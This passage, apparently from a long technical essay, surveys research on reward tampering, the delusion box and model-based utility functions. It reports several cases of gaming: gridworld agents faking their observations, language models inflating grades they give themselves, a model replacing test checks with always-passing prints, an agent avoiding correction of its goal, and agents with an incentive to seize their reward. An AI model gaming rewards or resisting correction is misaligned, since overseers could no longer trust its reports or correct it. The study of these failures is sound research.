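Random environments cause a further problem, because an observation can be surprising without being informative. Suppose an agent that seeks improbable observations knows that a coin is fair. Each outcome has a probability of ½, so the agent gets one bit of surprise from every flip but learns nothing. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduces a knowledge-seeker that does not count noise as information. It maximizes how much it expects its observations to change the probabilities it assigns to the competing environments, and flipping the coin does not change them.

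*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, tests the difference by starting them in a grid next to a tile that emits random observations. Two agents that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the revised knowledge-seeker explored normally. A delusion box that could generate random output would also be a noise source, so the original agent resists faking its observations only if the box is deterministic.

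### Survival

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and compare the other agents with it.

In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for the agent's code is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output 0. An optimal reward-seeker gets 1 per step from the box while it has its original code, and 0 after a replacement. Its rewards match the survival agent's utility exactly, so the two behave identically. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker find it harder to protect their code, because faking their observations prevents them from seeing threats to it. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but it has to keep learning as well as survive. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the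 best basis for artificial general intelligence.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The two threshold calculations are sound given their assumptions. The step from optimal agents to learning ones is weaker, because Ring and Orseau mostly say that they expect the same behavior in the long run.

### Tampering with the score and tampering with its inputs

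*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two easily confused faults. An agent can tamper with the function that scores outcomes, for example by rewriting its code or replacing its output, or it can leave the function unchanged and feed it false information.

The cleaning robot from the discussion of Dewey's work, which could take its owner's transmitter, can do either. Suppose it could also use two of its 100 steps to tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera, and that the floor stays dirty unless the robot cleans it.

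| Plan | Rewards received | Camera frames showing a clean floor | Steps with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Take the transmitter | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph over the camera | 0 | 98 | 0 |

A reward maximizer takes the transmitter. The fix is to score every plan by the agent's current utility function, whatever function it would have later. If θₜ is the setting of the reward function at step *t* and sₜ is the state of the world, a standard agent at step *k* maximizes the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over later steps. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ), so changing a later setting adds nothing to its score. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber (2007), and Dewey's reply to Welch relied on it.

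The fix of scoring plans by the agent's present function can also make the agent resist correction. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) explains that an agent has reason to want its future self to pursue the same goal, since the goal is then more likely to be achieved. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favors rocks, but a visit to the user would correct it. If the agent scores plans by its present function and foresees how the correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function would always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user.

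Neither version stops the robot from taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. If its present utility function counts frames that show a clean floor, taping up the photograph scores 98 and cleaning the floor scores 90. The function is working as designed, so the robot can get the higher score without changing it.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has the same fault. Its utility is a fixed function of its observations, which makes it one of Dewey's observation-utility maximizers, and it still uses the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat the box as a case of input tampering. That fits the goal-seeker well, but the reward-seeker overwrites the reward itself, so it is closer to the robot that takes the transmitter.

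If an agent needs its observations for planning, corrupting them makes it plan less well. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears if the scoring function has its own sensors, because the agent can then corrupt the function's inputs and keep its own observations accurate.

In principle, a history-based utility can rule out input tampering. If a specific policy reliably does the task, a utility function like the one in Dewey's proof can reward only that policy. But a designer who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly. Hibbard responds by computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its observations.

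### The tomato-watering test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned the delusion box into an experiment. An agent moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping onto their tiles. Each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. One tile contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered to it. A hidden performance score counts the plants that are actually watered.

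Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both programs learned to get high rewards by altering their observations, but had poor performance scores.

One objection is that the test may be unfair, because the agent may have no way to know that the bucket isn't a clever device, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. But the agent could find out by stepping off the tile and looking. After 50 steps under the bucket, a plant that started out watered has only a 0.97⁵⁰ chance, or about 22 percent, of never having dried out, whereas a sprinkler would have kept it wet. An agent rewarded for how the plants look has no reason to act on this evidence.

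Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the test to four language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao say GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with exploiting the observations.

This is weak evidence of deliberate faking. The prompts did not mention the task or the reward, so the models had no stated reason to water tomatoes. GPT-5-mini was also far from exploiting the bucket fully, since the maximum observed reward is roughly 55. Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not on the tomato task.

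### Language models that control their own reward

Africa and Ting gave language models a direct way to fake a reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete a task and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In a second, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, the models did not grade themselves.

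Grade inflation was largest for one-sentence summaries of news articles. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside evaluation and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. Inflating grades did not always replace doing the task. In arithmetic, Mistral did both and reached an accuracy of 0.75.

Control over the reward explains only part of the inflation. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. The difference of 0.37 is a better estimate of what the incentive added than the full 0.92. Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two small models, and that giving oneself a high grade is a very simple kind of manipulation.

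*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a test of tampering with the scoring function, in which a model writes code during training and can also edit the program that checks it. The model learns to replace the real checks with print statements that always pass.

Scoring plans by the current utility function would not directly fix either case, because it is meant for an agent that predicts the outcomes of its plans and evaluates them with that function. Africa and Ting's training method instead makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned an above-average reward, so it reinforces behavior that inflates the grade whether or not the model plans to fake it.

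## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

When Hibbard was writing *Model-based Utility Functions*, his dogs were out of sight. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he judged them reasonably happy. None of his observations at that moment showed a happy dog, so he relied on a mental model of his house that he had built from earlier observations.

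He also considers what would happen if he watched a film that evening. The film would show him scenes that never took place, but he knows that films are fiction. What he saw would update his model of the film's invented world but would not change his beliefs about the dogs.

Hibbard proposes that artificial agents should also learn a model first and then compute utility from it. A false picture should then affect the agent's utility only to the extent that the agent takes it as evidence.

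### The two steps

In the first step, the agent chooses the most probable model given its history *h*:

λ(h) = the program *q* with the highest value of P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

Here |q| is the length of the program in bits, and P(h | q) is the probability that the program produces the observations in *h* in response to the agent's actions. A model scores well if it is short and fits the history.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. A program that outputs 1 and 0 with equal chance gives them 0.125, so it would rank higher if it were just one bit shorter. More data can outweigh a difference in length, as in AIXI's mixture.

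The candidate programs are various kinds of hidden-state models. Hibbard's examples use dynamic Bayesian networks, which are lists of variables with a rule for how each variable's next value depends on the current ones. Nobody knows an algorithm that finds the best program, so in practice the agent settles for a good one.

In the second step, the agent computes utility. Let *z* be a sequence of internal states of the chosen model *q*, and let u_q(h, z) be the utility of the history and the states together. The agent doesn't know *z*, so it takes an average:

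u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

If the model gives a 90 percent chance that the dogs are resting in the kitchen (utility 1) and a 10 percent chance that they have escaped (utility 0), then u(h) is 0.9.

A new agent has no model yet, so Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that motivates it to learn a model. The agent later switches to the model-based utility function, but if the world is complicated, it may need to keep alternating between the two.

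### Rewriting a goal about states as a goal about histories

The second step turns a goal about hidden states into a history-based utility, which assigns a number to each history. This utility has the same expected value as the original goal under every policy.

To see why, take the probability that a policy π produces the history *h* while the model passes through the states *z*. This is a product of the policy's factors and the model's factors. The policy's factors depend only on *h*, because the agent never sees *z*. If we divide by P(h | π, q) to get the probability of *z* given *h*, the policy's factors cancel, so P(z | h, q) is the same for every policy. It follows that

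Σ_h P(h | π, q) · u(h) = Σ_h Σ_z P(h, z | π, q) · u_q(h, z)

The left side is the expected value of the history-based utility, and the right side is the expected value of the state-based one. Given a model, including the odds of its start states, we can rewrite any state-based utility this way. The figures of 0.6 and 0.3 for the blue and red envelopes were a simple case. (The rewriting preserves expected utility under the agent's own model, which leaves open how much the agent loses by not knowing the true one.)

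The rewriting only works in general if the history includes the agent's actions. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera shows a clean floor. This is good evidence that the floor is clean if the robot has left its camera alone, but no evidence if it has just taped a photograph over the lens. The camera shows the same picture in both cases, so a function of the observations alone must assign them the same utility.

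This is how Hibbard reconciles his proposal with Ring and Orseau's results on the delusion box. Their agents that fake observations have utility functions that depend only on observations, while his utility function also depends on actions. In the earlier comparison of the robot's three plans, a utility computed from the state of the floor gives 90 for cleaning and 0 for either kind of tampering. The robot can still tape up the photograph, but its model predicts that the floor would still be dirty.

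### A goal about a variable off the screen

Hibbard works through two small examples. The world in the first has three hidden variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is true or false. They change at every step:

- *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, except that with a probability of 1 percent it takes the opposite value;
- *r* takes the previous value of *s*;
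- *v* takes the previous value of *r*.

The agent has one sensor, *o*, that shows *s* and another, *p*, that shows *v*. It can override both to show any values it chooses, so it has a simple delusion box. At each step it also announces "true" or "false", and it gets utility 1 if its announcement matches *r*, "the environment variable that is not observed".

The agent first has to discover that *r* exists. As long as *s* makes no errors, the sensors usually run through a cycle of seven readings. The reading "*o* true, *p* false" occurs twice, followed once by "both false" and once by "both true", so the agent can't predict the next reading from the current one alone. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven positions. If the agent overrides its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes in the right place, so the position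 must be stored somewhere outside the sensors.

Hibbard argues that the shortest model that explains all this is the true one. He checked part of the argument by computer, trying 1,458 sets of simple rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He does not claim a complete proof, because coincidence could mislead the agent. For instance, if the errors in *s* happened to fall on steps when the agent announced "true", it might learn that its announcements affect *s*.

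Once an agent with working sensors has the right model, it announces the last reading of *o* and scores 1 every time. This works because *r* copies the previous value of *s*, which *o* has just shown.

If the agent overrides its sensors, it has to work out *s* from the model alone, and it no longer sees the errors. An error makes its value for *s* wrong at that step, and again two, three and four steps later. This pattern repeats every seven steps, so of the 70 possible errors in 70 blind steps, 40 affect the latest value. They cancel out in pairs, so the agent is right if an even number of them occurred. The probability of this is

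½ · (1 + 0.98⁴⁰) ≈ 0.72

where 0.98 is 1 minus twice the error rate. The agent's accuracy gradually falls to that of a coin flip:

| Blind steps | Possible errors that affect the latest value | Chance of announcing *r* correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

Even one blind step has a cost, so the agent leaves its sensors alone.

### A goal about a variable on the screen

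In the second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent does observe. The variable *s* takes a random value every fourth step and keeps it until the next draw. The agent's only sensor shows *s*, but the agent can override that sensor. The agent gets utility 1 when it correctly announces the next value of *s*.

If the agent watches its sensor, it is always right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + ½) / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps overriding the sensor, it averages only 0.5. Hibbard therefore concludes that this agent won't delude itself either.

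This comparison covers only always watching and never watching, and leaves out the policies in between. Once the agent has seen a new value of *s*, it knows the value will last three more steps. It could spend those steps in the delusion box, look again at the next pick, and still average 0.875. The example therefore gives the agent a reason to look every fourth step, but no reason to stay out of the box the rest of the time.

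### When an agent has a reason to look

Hibbard's general explanation is that an agent with a model-based utility has to keep observing the world to sharpen the probabilities in its utility formula. This is true in both examples because the agent has to make an announcement, and better information leads to better announcements.

But sharper probabilities don't raise utility on their own. Suppose an agent wants *r* to be true but can't affect it, and *r* has probability ½. If the agent doesn't look, its utility is ½. If it looks, its utility will be 1 or 0 with equal chance, which also averages ½. Similarly, checking on the dogs makes them no happier unless their owner would act on what he finds, such as by filling an empty water bowl.

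The same calculation shows why a model-based agent gains nothing by faking its observations. Its model already predicts the fake picture and treats it as uninformative, so the agent can't expect the picture to improve its estimate of the world. This conclusion is weaker than Hibbard's, because whether the agent keeps its sensors clear still depends on whether it has a use for the information.

Hibbard mentions that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. In the first example, if *s* never made errors, the agent could override its sensors forever and still announce *r* correctly. An agent that wrongly believed its world was deterministic would also see no harm in overriding its sensors, and it would then miss the evidence that it was wrong.

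Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown only by example that such agents don't delude themselves, and has no proof for any broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues likewise criticize him for explaining only in specific cases how model-based utilities solve the delusion-box problem.

### Relying on a single best model

The argument that faking doesn't benefit the agent also depends on the agent using the same model to predict a future and to evaluate it. Hibbard's original formulas don't guarantee this. They define the best model for a history *h*, but a planning agent considers many possible future histories, and each may have a different best model.

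Suppose an agent wants to own a winning lottery ticket and has a ticket in a sealed envelope. It assigns a probability of 60 percent to a model in which the ticket wins and 40 percent to one in which it loses. If it leaves the envelope sealed, the winning model will remain the most probable, and the utility computed from that model is 1. If it opens the envelope, it has a 40 percent chance of learning that the ticket loses, so opening it has an expected utility of only 0.6. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid learning whether the ticket wins.

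| How the agent uses its models | Leave the envelope sealed | Open it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best model for each future history | 1 | 0.6 |
| Keeps its current best model | 1 | 1 |
| Weighs both models by their probabilities | 0.6 | 0.6 |

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) fixes the model at a particular time and uses it to predict all longer histories. If the agent also uses that model to evaluate those histories, it no longer has a reason to avoid the evidence. However, it treats a ticket with a 60 percent chance of winning as a certain winner, and would refuse to swap it for one with a 90 percent chance.

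Weighing both models solves both problems, but the agent then has to find the ticket in every model it gives significant weight, which is harder than finding it in one.

### Hidden states that depend on program length

No evidence can favor the early-coin model over the late-coin model or the reverse, so the agent always chooses whichever program is shorter.

Which model is shorter depends on the language in which the agent writes its programs. If length depends on the number of states, the late-coin model is shorter, with four states to the early-coin model's five. Suppose the agent wants the coin to lie heads while the screen is blank. The late-coin model has no state to which this goal applies. In a programming language where the early-coin model was one bit shorter, the same agent with the same history would use a model that has such a state. Whether the goal applies to anything therefore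 depends on a convention about program length that no observation can test.

Hibbard's examples don't have this problem because the sensors reveal *r*. The sensor *o* shows its value one step before the agent needs it, and *p* shows it again one step later, so anyone with the sensor readings could check the agent's announcements. Neither example includes anything that the sensors never show, like the ticket in an envelope that burned unopened.

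*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports the assumption that a capable agent will have a world model. It shows that any agent able to generalize to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The model must be more accurate for the agent to perform better or achieve more complex goals. But two agents could predict equally well and still disagree about an unobserved state, such as whether a coin has landed.

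### Could the agent change its own goal?

Hibbard proves that an agent with no reason to fake its observations also won't rewrite its utility function to make it easier to satisfy. The proof requires that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or change the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

The proof relies on the agent judging each change by its present utility function, as Dewey argued in his exchange with Welch. A new policy could score higher only by choosing actions that are better under that function, but the present policy already chooses the best ones. Hibbard notes that this result doesn't depend on the utility being model-based.

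As a human example, Hibbard (2013) says in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. He concedes that this reasoning requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

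The proof also doesn't cover agents that take their values from people. If utility depends on how people rate an outcome, an agent could raise its utility by making people easier to please. In his 2015 paper, Hibbard has the agent compare how people would rate the same history before and after an action. If the rating rises because the action changed the people, the action gets a value of 0. He admits it is hard to imagine a proof that this would work, because the agent has to generalize from past actions to future ones.

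### Matching a description to a variable

Hibbard leaves one part of his second step unsolved. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so the function can't refer directly to the model's variables. Hibbard distinguishes three situations:

1. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the model and the utility function can be written together.
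2. If the designer knows something about the environment, the utility function can contain a description of what matters, which the agent matches to part of its model once it has learned one.
3. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible.

Hibbard places the physical world in the second category. A description could include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent would have to find the part of its model that represents John Smith, then the part that represents his health. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this exist and doesn't discuss how they would work. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

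The match is easy in his first example because exactly one variable fits the description "not observed", but even there it isn't guaranteed. Suppose we add a fourth variable that stores the previous value of *v*. The new model makes exactly the same predictions, but it has two unobserved variables, so both fit the description. The agent avoids this model only because it is longer.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, discusses the same difficulty for an AI that is trying to serve human values. In his account, people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which they infer rather than sense directly. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of others rather than patterns of light reaching their eyes. They also care about how these things really are, so a person who hopes that a long-lost friend is happy wants the friend to actually be happy and doesn't just want to believe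 it.

But these variables belong to a person's own model of the world. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, they correspond to in the world or in somebody else's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, when an AI's more accurate model would contain no ghosts to make happy.

An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts the person's mistakes. If it uses its own model, it may predict the world much better, but that model may have no variables that correspond to what the person values.

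Wentworth thinks at least some concepts carry over from one model to another. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern. This would help Hibbard's agent, which keeps a variable only if it helps explain the history, but not an agent that cares about the hidden face of the early coin, because including that face in its model adds nothing to its predictions.

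Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Most pictures of these worlds don't show it, so the person ranks them about as highly as worlds without a genocide. The pictures that do show mass graves are usually of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

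The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices don't show how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

In a comment under *The Pointers Problem*, a reader who had written about the problem earlier argues that designers shouldn't impose a general method for translating between models. People have already valued things that turned out not to exist, and they have views on how to revise their concepts when this happens. The reader thinks an AI should learn to handle such cases in ways people would endorse. This seems better than a fixed rule for things like ghosts, but the AI would still need to identify the people it should learn from, which is another matching problem.

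### Whether the goal concerns the world or the sensor

An agent may also find a match that fits the description well but isn't what the designer meant. As long as the cleaning robot's camera works, "the floor is clean" and "the camera shows a clean floor" are true at the same times. If the designer specifies the goal with pictures of clean floors, or by sending a signal whenever the floor is clean, those examples fit both statements.

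*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and finds that the agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to. If people send the agent a large reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

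The strength of this incentive depends on the probability the agent gives to each interpretation. Suppose the robot assigns probability *p* to its goal being about the camera frames, and 1 − *p* to its being about the floor itself. In the earlier comparison, cleaning is worth 90 under both interpretations. Taping a photograph over the lens is worth 98 if the goal is about the frames and 0 if it is about the floor, so its expected value is 98*p*. The robot prefers the photograph if *p* is above 90/98, or about 0.92. If the floor were so hard to clean that cleaning was worth only 40, a *p* of 0.41 would be enough.

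The wording of Hibbard's second example avoids the problem. It specifies "the *environment* variable that is observed", which fits *s* but not the sensor reading *o*. If the designer had instead given examples from times when the sensor was working, *s* and *o* would have fit them equally well.

A good model of the world doesn't help the robot choose between the two interpretations. The robot can take the photograph down and see that the floor is dirty, but it can't learn from this whether its designer cares about the floor or about the picture.

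## Valuing what an experiment would reveal

In Hibbard's approach, the designer describes a goal, and the agent has to match it to variables in whatever model it learns. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids this step by attaching value to the probabilities of the agent's possible future actions and observations. Every model of an environment has these probabilities in common, so the goal applies whichever model the agent uses.

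Kosoy starts with the donor in Dominica, whom she calls Alice. Alice may never see the person her gift saves, but she could go and look, because the people she wants to help exist and their well-being is measurable. Kosoy contrasts her with someone who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to how the world behaves, so no experiment could provide evidence that it was doing well. Kosoy's theory allows Alice's goal but not the monster-lover's, partly because an agent may be unable to learn how to pursue a goal like the monster-lover's.

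Designers also have a practical reason to want agents like Alice. They may want an agent to learn how well it is doing by asking people. Answering takes people's time, so the agent can't ask at every step, and it needs to value good results that nobody has reported to it yet.

### Instrumental states

In a hidden-state model, a state is only a label. Kosoy replaces it with an instrumental state, which consists of the odds of every future exchange the agent could have from that point on. We can build these states up by the number of steps they cover:

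- With zero steps there is nothing to predict, so there is only one instrumental state.
- With one step, an instrumental state gives the odds of each observation under each action.
- With *n* + 1 steps, it gives the odds of each observation under each action and, for every observation that can occur, the *n*-step instrumental state that follows.

Dropping the last step of an (*n* + 1)-step state gives an *n*-step state. A full instrumental state is an infinite sequence with one *n*-step state for each *n*, where dropping the last step of each state after the first gives the one before it.

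A full instrumental state is therefore the same thing as an environment, written μ(o₁…oₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ). Kosoy proves that two instrumental states are the same if they produce the same distribution over histories under every policy. Each hidden state *s* of a model has one instrumental state, I(s), which contains the predictions of an agent that knows it is in *s*. Interaction-equivalent hidden states have the same instrumental state.

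We can also mix instrumental states. A mixture of μ and ν, with weights *p* and 1 − *p*, gives every run of observations the average of its two probabilities:

(pμ + (1 − p)ν)(o₁…oₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = p · μ(o₁…oₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) + (1 − p) · ν(o₁…oₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)

The average is over the probabilities of whole runs, not the probabilities at each step. Suppose one machine lights a lamp with probability 0.9 at every step and another does so with probability 0.1. Under an even mixture of the two, the probability of two lit lamps in a row is ½ · (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41. The first lamp lights with probability 0.5, so if it lights, the second lights with probability 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. An agent that didn't know which machine it had would make the same prediction, because the first lit lamp is evidence for the machine that lights lamps more often.

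For the coin machine, I(H) is "heads at every step from now on" and I(T) is "tails at every step from now on". In the late-coin model, the undecided state U leads to H or T with equal probability, so I(U) = ½ · I(H) + ½ · I(T).

### Why a mixture gets the average reward

The space of instrumental states is easiest to picture with one step, two actions and two observations. Suppose an agent pulls a left or a right lever once, and a lamp then lights or stays dark. The agent's instrumental state is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the probability that the lamp lights if the agent pulls the left lever and *y* is the same for the right lever. Each number can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible states form a square. The corners represent the four deterministic machines: neither lever lights the lamp at (0, 0), only the left one does at (1, 0), only the right one does at (0, 1), and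 either one does at (1, 1).

The center of the square is an even mixture of two corners in two different ways:

½ · (0, 0) + ½ · (1, 1) = (½, ½) = ½ · (1, 0) + ½ · (0, 1)

On the left side, either both levers work or neither does, while on the right side exactly one works. The agent can pull only one lever, so it can't tell these two situations apart, just as it couldn't tell Armstrong's two models apart. This wouldn't happen if there were only one action, because an instrumental state would then be a probability distribution over runs of observations, which can be broken down into certainties in only one way.

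An instrumental reward function *R* gives a number to every instrumental state. Kosoy requires it to be affine, which means that a mixture gets the average of the rewards:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν)

She argues that no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms imply that the lottery is worth the average of its outcomes. If the mixture were worth anything else, the reward would depend on a feature of the model that no experiment could reveal.

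An affine reward on the square has the form R(x, y) = c + αx + βy. This form excludes some goals that sound sensible. For example, if the agent wanted exactly one lever to work, the center would be worth 0 by the first way of mixing and 1 by the second.

The requirement also changes how we should treat the goal of having the coin already lie heads while the screen is blank. For Hibbard's agent, whether this goal applied to anything depended on which model had the shorter program. The closest instrumental reward is the probability that the next screen will show heads, which is 1 in state H, 0 in state T and ½ in state U. While the screen is blank after the first call, the expected reward is ½ in both models, so the choice of model no longer matters. However, this reward doesn't distinguish a coin that has landed from one that hasn't.

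Kosoy also requires *R* to be continuous, so that events in the distant future make little difference to it. The goal that a lamp eventually light fails this requirement. A machine that first lights its lamp at step *n* behaves like a broken machine until then, but their values would differ by 1 however large *n* was.

### Every such reward is the average result of an experiment

Kosoy gives a second definition of these rewards, in terms of experiments. An experiment consists of a policy π that can stop instead of taking another action, and a rule *r* that gives a bounded score to the history at that point. The policy must stop with probability 1 in every environment. If the experiment starts in instrumental state μ, its expected score is

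R(μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · r(h)

where the sum runs over the histories at which it can stop and P includes the probability of stopping there.

By Theorem 1, this *R* is continuous and affine for every such experiment, and conversely, for every continuous affine *R* with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose expected score is R(μ) in every state μ.

Mixing two states mixes the probabilities of all histories in the same proportions, so the expected score of the mixture is the average of the two states' expected scores, weighted in those proportions. For continuity, Kosoy shows that if an experiment stops with probability 1 in every environment, the chance that it lasts more than *n* steps goes to zero uniformly across environments as *n* grows. Differences between environments in the distant future therefore have little effect on the score.

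The second part is harder, because a reward can depend on what several actions would do while an experiment can take only one of them. Suppose R(x, y) = 0.6x + 0.2y on the square. The agent can't pull both levers, but it can choose one at random, pulling the left lever with probability 0.75 and the right one with probability 0.25. If it scores 0.8 when the lamp lights and 0 when it doesn't, its expected score is

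0.75 · 0.8 · x + 0.25 · 0.8 · y = 0.6x + 0.2y

For rewards that depend on more steps, Kosoy repeats this construction after each observation. If a reward depends on the infinite future, she writes it as an approximation that covers finitely many steps plus a series of shrinking corrections. The experiment then measures only one of these terms, chosen at random, and the score is scaled up to compensate for the terms that might have been chosen instead. Some corrections are negative, so some scores must be negative too.

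One run of the experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward, but that estimate can be far from the true value. When *x* and *y* are both ½, the reward in the lever example is 0.4, but a single run gives either 0 or 0.8. The agent may be unable to repeat the run, since the experiment can destroy the state it measures.

The agent also never has to run the experiment. R(μ) is the average score the experiment would produce if it started now, and an agent that understands its environment can predict this. For example, the experiment could be to open a sealed envelope and score 1 if the ticket inside wins. An agent that has learned that 60 percent of blue envelopes win can assign 0.6 to a blue envelope without ever opening it.

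This helps with the argument from learning. In the rival model, blue envelopes hold winning tickets only if somebody is going to open them. Both models make the same predictions about what happens when the agent opens an envelope, so they give the same instrumental state and the same reward, and the agent doesn't need to decide between them.

A critic could reply that the agent's goal has changed from having a winning ticket to having a ticket that would win if the agent looked. I(s) can't express the difference, so Kosoy's position requires treating these as the same goal. That seems harmless for lottery tickets, but it is a substantive claim that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

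### The box with the shutter

Kosoy's own example is Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers control mechanical arms that can bend scrap metal inside the box, and the sounds they make give only hints about what is happening. Mice in the box also wreck things. Clippy can see the metal by opening a shutter over a glass window, but opening it makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have made, and Clippy can't control them while it is open.

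The obvious experiment is to open the shutter and count the paperclips. The reward at any moment is the number Clippy would expect to see if it opened the shutter then.

Suppose a certain sequence of five lever pulls makes ten paperclips, and ignore the mice. In its 100 steps, Clippy could make the paperclips once and keep the shutter closed, or open the shutter at every sixth step and start again.

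| Plan | Total paperclips seen | Paperclips in the box, summed over the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Make them once and never look | 0 | 960 |
| Make them, look, and start again | 160 | 160 |

An agent that scores only the paperclips it sees prefers to look, although looking destroys them. With the instrumental reward, Clippy prefers to keep the shutter closed. It needs to know that the five pulls work, so it would be sensible to open the shutter a few times early on and then stop. Looking helps Clippy learn, as it did for Hibbard's agents, but isn't its goal.

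The choice of experiment also determines which kinds of faking raise the agent's expected score. If the cleaning robot's experiment is to look through its camera, the robot can raise its expected score by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. This doesn't work if the experiment includes clearing the lens before looking. The same approach works against Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the agent chooses the box's program anew at every step. The experiment can set the program to the identity function before looking, so that the result depends on the inner environment.

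Instrumental reward functions would still not prevent all faking. If the robot could install a false picture that none of its later actions could remove or expose, its instrumental state would be the same as if the floor were clean. Every instrumental reward function would therefore value the false picture and the clean floor equally. This is a flaw if the designer cares about more than what the robot could discover, as someone who wants a clean floor presumably does.

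The designer also has to specify a reward for every possible instrumental state, including ones that nobody has thought of. Kosoy suggests starting with a reward on the states of a familiar model and extending it to the rest, but there are usually many affine extensions. If the model's instrumental states are mixtures of one another, there may be none. One of her suggestions is to choose the extension whose experiment has the shortest program. She leaves this for future research, so the problem of telling the agent what we mean remains in a different form.

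### Is a state nothing but its predictions?

Instrumental states closely resemble an older idea in machine learning. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed describing a system's state by predictions about it. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction as the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. They hold that someone who knew the outcome of every possible test would know everything about the system. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) makes the same claim about the expected outcomes of tests.

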